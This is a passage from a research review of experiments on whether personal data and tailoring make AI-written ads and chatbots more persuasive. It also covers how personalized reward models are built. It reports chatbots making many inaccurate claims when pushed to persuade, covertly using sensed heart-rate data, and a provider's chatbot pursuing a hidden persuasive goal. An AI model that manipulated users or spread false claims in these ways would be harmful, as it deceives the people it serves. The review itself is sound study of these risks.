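|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | 1,788 in seven experiments | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Big Five traits, moral values and others | Ratings and stated willingness to pay | Yes for a trip, not significant for sneakers |
| Simchon and colleagues | About 800 in each of two experiments with AI-written ads | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Openness | Rated persuasiveness | Not tested |
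| Hackenburg and Margetts | A large online sample that leaned Democratic | GPT-4 | Demographics and politics | Attitudes on four issues | None |
| Argyle and colleagues | 1,862 and 1,819 in two experiments | GPT-4 | Demographics and politics | Attitudes and voting intention | None clear |

These models are now several generations old, so the results are a record of what AI could do in 2023 and 2024.

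In their first experiments, Matz and colleagues asked people to compare an ad written for people at one end of a personality trait with an ad written for people at the other end. The prompts used to generate the ads were very simple, such as a request for an iPhone ad for someone "reserved and quiet". People tended to prefer ads that matched their own openness or extraversion. Matching on conscientiousness had an effect for phones but not for sneakers, and matching on agreeableness never had a significant effect. Telling participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no detectable difference. Because these experiments compared matched ads with mismatched ones, they don't show how much matching adds over a generic ad.

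Only the last experiment included generic ads. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personality they had measured months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote each of them ads aimed at their most extreme trait. For people low in conscientiousness, an ad for a weekend in Rome included the line "who cares about schedules and plans?" People whose first Rome ad was personalized said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people whose first Rome ad was generic. When the researchers compared each person's answers to the two ads, the difference was $58.

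The personalized ads for Nike sneakers brought no significant gain. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip offers more to personalize than a pair of shoes, which is plausible, but the prompts also differed. ChatGPT received the name of the trait for the Rome ads and a description such as "disorganized and careless" for the sneaker ads, and the description may have produced worse ads. Participants did not have to buy anything in either case.

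Simchon and colleagues tested whether readers rated an ad lower when its predicted appeal to open people was further from their own openness. They had no generic ads for comparison. With the ads that ChatGPT had rephrased, each extra standard deviation of distance lowered the rating by 0.03 points on a five-point scale. With GPT-3's ads, the drop was 0.01 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. Real political ads showed a larger drop of 0.07 to 0.08 points, but they were a less clean test of wording than the AI-written pairs because they also differed in subject, so readers may have been reacting to the political cause.

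Hackenburg and Margetts asked participants for details such as their age, gender and party, then had GPT-4 write short messages on one of four political issues. Some participants received a message tailored to their real details, others one tailored to false details, and others an untargeted message. Averaged over the four issues, the untargeted messages moved attitudes by 6.2 percentage points compared with a control group, the accurately targeted ones by 4.8, and the falsely targeted ones by 3.1. The difference between the untargeted and accurately targeted messages could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more details about the reader did not reliably make its messages more persuasive.

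Their results on support for NATO show how much the choice of comparison matters. Untargeted messages moved attitudes by 8.4 points, accurately targeted messages by 5.6, and falsely targeted messages by 1.0. A campaign would therefore have gained more support without targeting. If the researchers had left out the untargeted group, they could have reported that accurate targeting made the messages nearly six times as effective.

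Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-4 even more information, including religion, occupation, income and city. The model's messages argued against participants' existing views on immigration or on the role of teachers' political opinions in the classroom. The study also tested conversations. Most of the AI approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than the generic ones.

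The study could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points. For a message that moves attitudes by 3 points, that is a 50% improvement, so tailoring could have made the messages a third more effective without the study detecting it. The evidence rules out a large gain, but tailoring could still help enough for a campaign to pay for it.

Argyle and colleagues also found that the tailored and generic messages differed in presentation, but that one-sentence summaries of their main arguments overlapped heavily. This suited the researchers, who wanted to isolate tailoring from argument quality. It also means that GPT-4 mostly gave people the same reasons in different words, whereas motivational matching usually changes the reasons.

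### Are demographics the wrong thing to match?

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz responded to Hackenburg and Margetts in a letter to the journal. According to Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, the letter gave two explanations for the missing effect: GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough, and the study had used simple demographics instead of rich psychological characteristics, so the result was to be expected.

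Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point. In their study, people who received accurately targeted messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who received untargeted ones to say the message would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves. They called the second point puzzling, because decades of research show that characteristics like age, race and party strongly shape political attitudes. Campaigns can also obtain this information, unlike psychological profiles. They said they had not concluded that personalization doesn't work, and quoted their paper's prediction that later models or different methods might do better.

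Teeny and Matz seem right that demographics are a poor basis for tailoring, even though demographics predict opinions well. Knowing people's party may help a campaign guess what they think of NATO, but the campaign needs to know which argument would change their minds. If Democrats and Republicans start from different positions but respond to the same argument, knowing their party doesn't help the campaign choose a message. Hackenburg and Margetts themselves cite research in which persuasive political messages moved different demographic groups in broadly similar ways. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues report that earlier reviews of other kinds of matching, mostly to demographics and beliefs, usually found correlations below 0.10, about half the average for matching to motives.

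This can't be the whole explanation. Both GPT-4 studies also used political affiliation, which is partly informative about a person's values, and the 2025 experiment with the crime-prevention nonprofit found that strong partisans did respond better to ads that matched their politics. GPT-4 may have represented each group too crudely. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that RLHF can push a model toward a group's most common opinion, so that a message for Democrats fits a stereotype that many Democrats don't match. Personalized reward models are supposed to avoid this kind of averaging.

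A campaign that knows only its voters' age and party can't match messages to their personality, however well matching might work. If it infers personality from other data, some of its messages will be mismatched.

### Do people do what they rate as persuasive?

In their reply, Hackenburg and Margetts also stressed that they had measured attitude change directly, unlike several of the studies that Teeny and Matz cited. A participant can rate an ad as persuasive without changing their own attitude. The average of 0.20 in Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues' review excludes people's evaluations of the messages themselves.

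Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions, but that leaves more than 80% of the variation in those outcomes unexplained. In one experiment by Matz and colleagues, 320 people each saw just one iPhone ad and one speech about climate change. They rated the matched messages as more effective, but Matz and colleagues detected no increase in their willingness to pay for the phone or donate to the politician. Matz and colleagues note that self-reports often respond more strongly than behavior, and that small effects on behavior may require larger samples or repeated exposure.

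*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants read six social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. Participants could divide a real bonus of ten cents among the charities or keep some or all of it. People had written three of the posts and GPT-4.5 the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to a very different kind of reader.

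In the first experiment, with 658 participants, personalized posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, but falsely personalized posts did worse than personalized ones. In the second, with 642 participants, the average personalized post received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a falsely personalized one. The second experiment used new human writers, who were asked to write for people like themselves, and this might have improved the personalized posts. But it reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment, and the gain from personalization did not differ detectably between human and AI posts, so it is unclear why the result changed.

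Ratings would have been misleading in the second experiment too. Personalized posts as a whole raised more money, but participants rated GPT-4.5's personalized posts no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 versus 4.94 on a seven-point scale). Ratings can therefore miss an effect on behavior, as they did here, or suggest one that isn't there, as in the study by Matz and colleagues, where people preferred matched messages but didn't offer to pay more.

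The difference in donations, 13.7% versus 11.1% of a ten-cent bonus, was only about a quarter of a cent. All six charities competed for that bonus on the same page, so the personalized posts may have taken money from the other charities without making anyone more generous. That could still help an individual charity, but measuring the effect on total giving would require showing different people different kinds of appeals.

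### How much room does a good generic message leave?

Generic messages are often written to appeal to as many people as possible. As Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out, mass advertising in the United States often appeals to individualistic values, so it already matches much of the audience reasonably well. Matching adds more when people want different things from the same product. A weekend in Rome can be advertised to one person for its nightlife and to another for its ancient history, but there may be fewer distinct reasons to support sanctions on China.

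On that issue, the untargeted messages in the study by Hackenburg and Margetts moved attitudes by 11.9 points and the accurately targeted ones by 7.3, a difference well beyond chance. Tailoring may have led GPT-4 away from its best argument, because fitting a short message to a young, religious, college-educated reader may leave no room for a stronger argument that works for almost everyone.

Recent studies suggest that advertisers could gain from using AI to write ads, even without building profiles of their readers. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) first compared AI-written and human-written ads aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism. The 400 participants chose the AI's ads 51.1% of the time, about as often as the human-written ones. In a second experiment, with 800 participants, the ads used broadly applicable techniques such as appeals to authority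 or scarcity, and participants chose the AI's ads 59.1% of the time. Neither experiment compared personalized ads with generic ones, so the results don't show that broad appeals are better.

Caffier and colleagues' results support this. In their second experiment, the average AI-written post received 13.3% of the bonus and the average human-written post 10.5%. This 2.8-point gap is about as large as the gain from personalization in the same experiment. AI writing had an advantage in both experiments, whereas personalization produced a gain only in the second. But the human writers were not professional fundraisers, so a charity with good copywriters might gain less from AI writing.

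None of these experiments with AI-written messages combined matching to a psychological trait, a generic message for comparison and a measure of actual behavior. The Rome experiment had the first two but measured only what people said they would spend. The donation experiments used real money but matched the posts to demographics and broad political and religious leanings. An experiment with all three would be a much better test of whether a personality profile helps a persuader who already has a good generic message.

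## Does personal information make a conversational AI more persuasive?

Personal information makes a conversational AI only slightly more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the question. Conversations with an AI that had no data about the person moved political attitudes by an average of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, and giving the AI personal data added 0.43 points. Conversation itself matters much more. People who read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 shifted by 6.9 points, while those who discussed the issue with the model shifted by about 10.5.

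How persuasive an AI is in conversation is therefore a separate question from how much a profile adds to its persuasiveness. An experiment that compares an AI with a profile to a human without one can't separate the two effects. To measure the value of the profile, researchers need to test the same AI with and without it, just as the studies of single matched messages needed a generic message for comparison.

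### The GPT-4 debates

An earlier and much smaller study suggested a bigger role for personal data. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and the researchers prompted GPT-4 to use these details to choose more convincing arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

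The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data. It gives the change in the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent's side.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

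The 81% means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64% of the time, where 50% would be parity. It does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people. The average difference was 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Part of this gap arose because participants who debated humans tended to become more convinced of the side they had been told to argue.

The 81% also combines the effect of switching from a human to GPT-4 with the effect of the personal data. The odds were 49% higher for GPT-4 with personal data than for GPT-4 without it, but the confidence interval ran from −3% to +128%, which is compatible with no benefit or with a doubling of the odds. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, changed the p-value to 0.07 and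 now say that the comparison can't establish that personal data helped. The evidence was weak even before the correction, because there were only 150 debates of each kind.

The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. This unusual restriction meant it could make very few arguments.

### Personal data compared with other methods

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position, chatted with an AI that tried to persuade them of it, and rated it again. They only had to stay for two turns to get paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

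The researchers tried three kinds of personalization. The simplest added the participant's initial attitude and their reasons for it to the chatbot's instructions. The other two also used details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. One trained the chatbot on conversations that included this information, and the other gave the information to a second model that chose among the chatbot's possible replies.

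The researchers call this second model a reward model, but it predicted attitude change instead of approval. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to estimate how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. The researchers tested the reward model with and without personal data.

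The table shows how much each method added to the AI's effect on attitudes, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Method | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, average of all three kinds | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| A prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Persuasion reward model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Persuasion reward model, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |

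The persuasion reward model was most useful for a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. It raised that model's effect from 5.9 to 9.0 points, slightly more than the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people with modest resources could therefore build a capable persuader without using a commercial model or getting around its safeguards.

The paper concludes that training and prompting increase persuasion more than personalization does. This is clearly right for prompting, but the reward model had a large advantage over personal data only with open models. In the third experiment, which used only commercial models, the reward model added 0.80 points, while personal data added 0.77 points to the same models without the reward model. Both methods had small effects on models that were already good persuaders.

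The experiments' closest test of scoring replies for a particular reader was giving the persuasion reward model personal data. With open models, this added about 0.9 points, though the confidence intervals only just excluded zero. With commercial models in the third experiment, it added 0.35 points, which could easily be chance. Scoring replies for an individual may therefore work better than scoring them for the average person, but every estimated gain was under one point.

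One reason for the small gains may be that participants explained their views as they talked, so even a chatbot without a profile could tailor its replies to them. The supplied data was also mostly demographic and political, with no Big Five scores, so Teeny and Matz's objection to the earlier GPT-4 study applies here too.

However, one result suggests that psychological matching would not easily have made the AI more persuasive. Some participants talked to an AI prompted to use moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the other person's core values and is close to motivational matching. This prompt moved attitudes by 0.8 points less than one that just told the AI to be as persuasive as possible. Nobody had measured participants' values in advance, so the models had to guess them and may have guessed badly.

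### Facts that aren't true

The most persuasive prompt was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, but it also made the AI's claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. With the facts prompt, the share fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 82% to 72% for GPT-4.5 in the third experiment. The persuasion reward model also made open models less accurate, by about 2 percentage points.

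The researchers think that false claims are a side effect of making more claims, not the reason the models persuade. When they told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison of all the conditions gives better evidence, because among those with the same total number of claims, the ones with more false claims were no more persuasive.

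The distinction may not matter much to the person talking to the AI. The researchers' most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personalization moved attitudes by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. With these combinations, the AI also made more than 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of which were inaccurate.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

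Whether AI persuades better than people do is a separate question from whether personal information helps it, and the evidence has changed quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies and found an average difference between AI and human persuasiveness of 0.02 standard deviations, practically zero. Results varied a lot between studies. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Seven of the comparisons used single messages, and in five of those the messages came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Only one comparison, from the GPT-4 debates, gave the AI personal data.

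Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against much stronger human persuaders. Participants in the UK discussed a policy issue by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers, 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

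The AI, which was instructed to provide information, was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. It moved attitudes 8.2 points more than the ordinary workers did, 5.9 more than the canvassers and 5.6 more than the tournament's best. In the study that included the debaters, the AI moved attitudes 6.0 points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

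Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching, but they still lost to the AI by 4.1 points. During the coaching, they practiced against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and people said that they had learned less and that its arguments were weaker. Their ratings of how well it understood them also fell, but only about half as much.

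Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. A correlation between group averages can't prove that the claims did the persuading, and the experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. But the two results are consistent with each other and with the 2025 finding that the prompt asking for facts worked best. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the persuader had lied.

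Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. People who hear more arguments may also be more likely to hear the one that works on them.

The third explanation would also account for the small benefit of personal data. A profile helps a persuader choose the right argument, but an AI that can make 37 claims in a quarter of an hour doesn't have to choose. Personal data appeared to help more in the debates, where GPT-4 had room for only two sentences and so had to choose, but the debates were too small to be conclusive. A direct test would give personal data to an AI limited to human length and speed, and these experiments didn't include one.

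### From attitudes to donations

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But across their experiments, with 14,779 people, they found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behavior most. How much an AI changes people's attitudes may therefore be a poor guide to how much it changes their behavior.

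The study of expert persuaders separately tested behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to get participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. The AI was prompted to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

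The AI was thus more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but its lead was about 15 pence per person, and the money was a bonus participants had just received. Most of that lead came from larger gifts, as the AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points over the canvassers. Nobody knows whether the same approach would work for a monthly direct debit or a vote. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier conversations had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

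### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

The personal data discussed so far describes someone before the conversation starts. A headset or smartwatch could also send a chatbot data on how the person is reacting to it, without the person's knowledge. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a small experiment on this. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of these, the chatbot received measurements of how much their heart rate and pupil size had varied during their last turn. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

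While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with sensing and 12 of 46 without, excluding three that began from a neutral opinion. These differences are large. Unlike the persuasiveness ratings, the movement in attitudes showed no clear sign of shrinking after the sensing was disclosed.

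But the experiment doesn't show that the signals caused these effects, because in the sensing conversations the chatbot also received instructions to infer the participant's emotional state, choose a suitable tone and adapt to it. In the other conversations, it received neither the signals nor the instructions. The instructions alone might have made it more persuasive, perhaps by making it more assertive. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off.

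In an earlier test, Wei and colleagues separated the effect of the signals from that of the instructions. Judges saw adaptation to emotion in nearly all replies when the chatbot had both, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. The signals evidently changed what the chatbot wrote, but it remains unknown whether they made it more persuasive. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with someone else's heart rate would be a good test.

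This chatbot, too, could write at most two sentences at a time. So the two studies with the most striking results for personal information both tested an AI that couldn't give people many facts at once. They were also by far the smallest studies, and small studies often produce large effects by chance.

### Would it work outside an experiment?

Nearly all these studies paid their participants, and the conversations were long by the standards of political advertising. In the study of expert persuaders, the typical attitude conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2025 that people may not choose to sit through demanding political discussions with an AI without being paid, and that this could be the most important limit on its influence.

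The effects also fade. When researchers followed up with participants 5 to 10 months after the 2026 attitude experiments, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. If one voter in twenty agreed to chat with a campaign's AI, and the chats worked as well as they did in the experiments, the average attitude across the electorate would move by about 0.6 points at first and about 0.1 points some months later. The opposing campaign could also run a chatbot.

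There are good arguments on the other side. Any detectable effect ten months after a single conversation is unusual, and it is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. The 2025 participants stayed for seven turns, though they needed only two to get paid. Effects also appear when the conversation is about a candidate instead of a policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris. A campaign would not need to move many people to change the result of a close election.

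Labeling messages as AI-generated may not offer much protection either. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, research so far has not found that labels make such messages less persuasive. They also cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public. Nobody has shown that these conversations have changed the result of an election, and none of the experiments here tried to measure that.

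The skeptics seem right about campaigns, at least for now. A campaign has to find people, get their attention and keep it for 15 minutes, and better arguments don't solve the first two problems. A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have those two problems. Hundreds of millions of people start conversations with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a chatbot with a hidden goal would not need to recruit an audience. It could also return to a subject many times, and researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, or whether they fade as the effects of a single conversation do.

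Such a company would also have far more information about its users than the AI had in the experiments that found a gain of 0.43 points. Those experiments gave the AI each person's answers to a short questionnaire and let it talk to them about an issue once. A chatbot provider may have months of someone's conversations and a record of which answers they liked.

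## How does a model learn what one person will approve of?

A personalized reward model combines patterns learned from many people with a little information about one person, usually their past choices between responses. So far, this has predicted real people's choices only slightly better than a shared model does. In *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li et al., 2026), the best of several methods beat a comparable shared model by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. A method from Alibaba gained 2 to 5 points on a different benchmark, and more when it used extra computation. Some gains exceed 25 points with simulated users, who are much easier to predict than real people.

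### Making the score depend on the reader

To personalize the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice, developers let the scores vary by user. In the simplest version, they describe each response by a few features, multiply each feature by the weight that the user gives it, and add up the results:

score of A for user u = (u's weight on feature 1 × feature 1 of A) + (u's weight on feature 2 × feature 2 of A) + …

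Suppose a user's vector is (1.2, −0.4), where the first number is the weight on warmth and the second is the weight on brevity. This user likes warmth and mildly dislikes brevity. If response A scores 0.5 higher than response B on both features, the difference in total score is 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the formula predicts a 60% chance that the user will prefer A. For a user with the vector (0.2, −1.0), the difference is −0.4 and the chance is 40%. Both users like warmth and dislike brevity, but to different degrees, so the model would show them different responses.

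Training fits the weights to the user's choices. Suppose the first user picks B. Training moves the weights to make this choice more probable, and the less probable the choice was, the further it moves them. With a step size of 1, each weight falls by 0.3, which is the probability the model had given to A (0.6) times the difference in the feature (0.5). The new weights are (0.9, −0.7), and the predicted chance of A drops to 52.5%.

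Both weights fell by the same amount because a single choice can't show whether A was too warm or too short. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues call this problem preference attribution in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025). Solving it takes more comparisons, for example between two equally short responses that differ in warmth. Choices also can't show whether the user liked either response, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged.

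The formula may be slightly wrong. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from anonymous chatbots and each chatbot gets one score on a leaderboard. The scores gave the wrong odds when closely related chatbots, such as two versions of the same one, were compared. Reward models often train on pairs of answers from one chatbot, so they might have the same problem, but the paper offers this only as a hypothesis.

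In a real reward model, a language model turns each response into a long list of numbers, and training finds the combinations that predict people's choices. These combinations aren't labeled "warmth" or "brevity", so the resulting user vector has no obvious meaning. Whether anyone could read personality traits from it is a separate question.

### Inferring a user vector from a few choices

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), an influential design from 2024, uses two networks. The encoder turns a user's past comparisons into a user vector and estimates the vector's uncertainty. The decoder takes that vector, a prompt and a response, and produces a score. Developers train both networks together on many people's choices. The encoder can then convert a few comparisons from a new user into a vector without further training.

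Training also includes a penalty that pulls all user vectors toward the same bell curve, so that a few noisy choices don't shift a user's vector too far. But the decoder can predict many choices from the prompt and response alone, so it can learn to ignore the user vector. The encoder can then satisfy the penalty by giving every user nearly the same vector, a failure called posterior collapse. The result is a shared reward model that favors the majority, as before.

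In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found this failure on UF-P-4, a benchmark with four types of simulated user, who care about helpfulness, honesty, following instructions or truthfulness. VPL collapsed at every penalty strength they tried. With the larger of their two language models, it predicted 57.1% of choices correctly, compared with 57.4% for a shared model.

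To keep the encoder from giving everyone the same vector, they invent a counterpart for each user who made the opposite choice in every comparison, and they train the encoder to give the two users vectors that point in opposite directions. This raised accuracy on UF-P-4 to 62.2%, 4.8 points above the shared model. On UF-P-2, which has only two types of user, the gain was 1.1 points.

### Mixing shared reward functions

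Another design trains a small set of reward functions on everyone's choices and stores only how much each function counts for each user. It works like the example with warmth and brevity, except that the model learns the features during training. The LoRe method does this directly, while PAL describes each user as a blend of a few typical users.

A cruder option is to sort people into groups and train a reward model for each group. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) tried this in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, with two groups made up of 21 people in total who had judged summaries of Reddit posts. The group models predicted 52.7% and 53.2% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for the shared model. All three figures are barely better than guessing. The paper also doesn't report the shared model's accuracy for each group separately, so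 even this small gain is uncertain.

A few choices can easily give a false impression of someone's tastes. Cai and colleagues address this with meta-learning, which means training a model to adapt well. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), repeatedly rehearses the arrival of a new user:

1. Start from a set of weights that is the same for everyone.
2. Take one person's recorded choices and adjust the weights slightly to fit a tenth of them.
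3. Test the adjusted weights on the other nine tenths.
4. Change the starting weights and the shared reward functions so that the same kind of adjustment would predict better next time.

The fourth step puts more emphasis on people whom the model still predicts badly after the adjustment. After training, one or a few small adjustments to the starting weights produce the weights for a new user.

Cai and colleagues tested MRM on PRISM, a dataset in which people from around the world rated chatbot answers, often on values or controversial subjects. Without the meta-learning rehearsals, fitting weights to each person gave an accuracy of 63.1%, worse than the 64.4% of a shared model. With them, accuracy rose to 64.9%.

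MRM stores very little about each person. Cai and colleagues used two reward functions, so each user vector was two numbers, and adding more functions made no noticeable difference. This may be because a few conversations don't contain enough information to estimate more than two weights, rather than because people's tastes are simple.

### Putting past choices in the prompt

A developer can also describe the user in words and prompt a language model to predict which response that person would prefer. Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, uses the model to generate possible reasons for each of the user's past choices and keeps the sets of reasons that best predict the user's other choices. The model then condenses these reasons into a short persona. The final prompt contains the persona and some of the user's most informative past choices.

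People can read a persona, unlike a user vector, but these personas were not very specific to their owners. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched its owner's statement. With the largest model they used, 56% of personas matched. When they paired personas with randomly chosen people, 46–47% matched.

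*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the Alibaba method, tailors the description to the question as well as the user. The model uses three of the user's past choices to describe what they probably want in the current situation, then turns that description into a scoring rubric. When one PRISM user asked for music recommendations, the rubric gave 30 of its 100 points to specific, helpful suggestions and 10 to a breadth of ideas. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, the rubric gave 15 points to philosophical engagement.

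With extra computation, P-GenRM can write many rubrics for the same user, add rubrics based on similar users, and average the scores. On choices from Chatbot Arena, rubrics from similar users alone were less accurate (66.9%) than a single rubric based on the user's own choices (72.7%).

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of past choices. Accuracy was 59.8% with one, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. They argue that three is the minimum needed to show a consistent pattern. The eight-point jump from two to three is suspiciously large, and may well be smaller in reality, because each figure has a standard error of about two points. Ryan and colleagues found a steadier improvement with SynthesizeMe, of about 0.8 points for each additional comparison.

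A model may also use a person's past choices without learning from them what that person prefers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested this by swapping the labels on past comparisons, so that every response the user had chosen appeared as rejected and vice versa. The swapped labels describe someone with the opposite tastes, so many predictions should change, but the models kept 86% of their originally correct predictions.

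The models did make some use of the past choices. In one case, including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the subjects of earlier questions. They tested only very small language models, with about half a billion and one billion parameters, so larger models might pass the same test.

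### Adjusting the model for each user

Wang and colleagues instead use test-time training, which changes a small part of the reward model's own weights when it scores responses for a particular user. For each past comparison, the model computes a list of numbers for the chosen response and another for the rejected one. The difference between the two lists determines how the weights change. Afterward, the model gives higher scores to responses that resemble the user's past choices and lower scores to those that resemble the rejected ones.

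These changes add up, so what the method learns about a person amounts to one long list of numbers for each part of the model it changes, which is another kind of user vector. Swapping the labels on all the past comparisons flips the sign of every number, so the adjustment should reverse too. When Wang and colleagues repeated their label-swapping test, 78% of the initially correct predictions changed. The method was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting past choices in the prompt, because the model doesn't have to process those choices again for every new response.

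On UF-P-2, test-time training predicted 75.4% of choices, compared with 49.9% for a shared model. The gains were smaller on UF-P-4 (64.0% versus 58.4%) and PersonalLLM (61.3% versus 48.8%). All three benchmarks use simulated users.

### How much accuracy does personalization add?

The table compares the five designs. The gains are in percentage points over a shared model trained on the same kind of data. "Reddit" refers to judgments of summaries of Reddit posts.

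| Design | Stored about each person | Past choices used | Gain with real people | Gain with simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent user variable (VPL) | A user vector | About 3 conversations (PRISM) or 50–150 choices (Reddit) | −0.1 (PRISM), −0.3 (Reddit) | 1 to 5, with Kim and Kim's remedy |
| Weighted mix (LoRe) | One weight per reward function | Same as above | −1.4 (PRISM), +0.5 (Reddit) | — |
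| Meta-learning (MRM) | Two weights | Same as above | +0.5 (PRISM), +1.2 (Reddit) | 1 to 21 |
| Past choices in the prompt (P-GenRM) | Three past choices and a written rubric | 3 | +2.1 (PRISM), +5.5 (Chatbot Arena) | 2 to 6, with past choices but no rubric |
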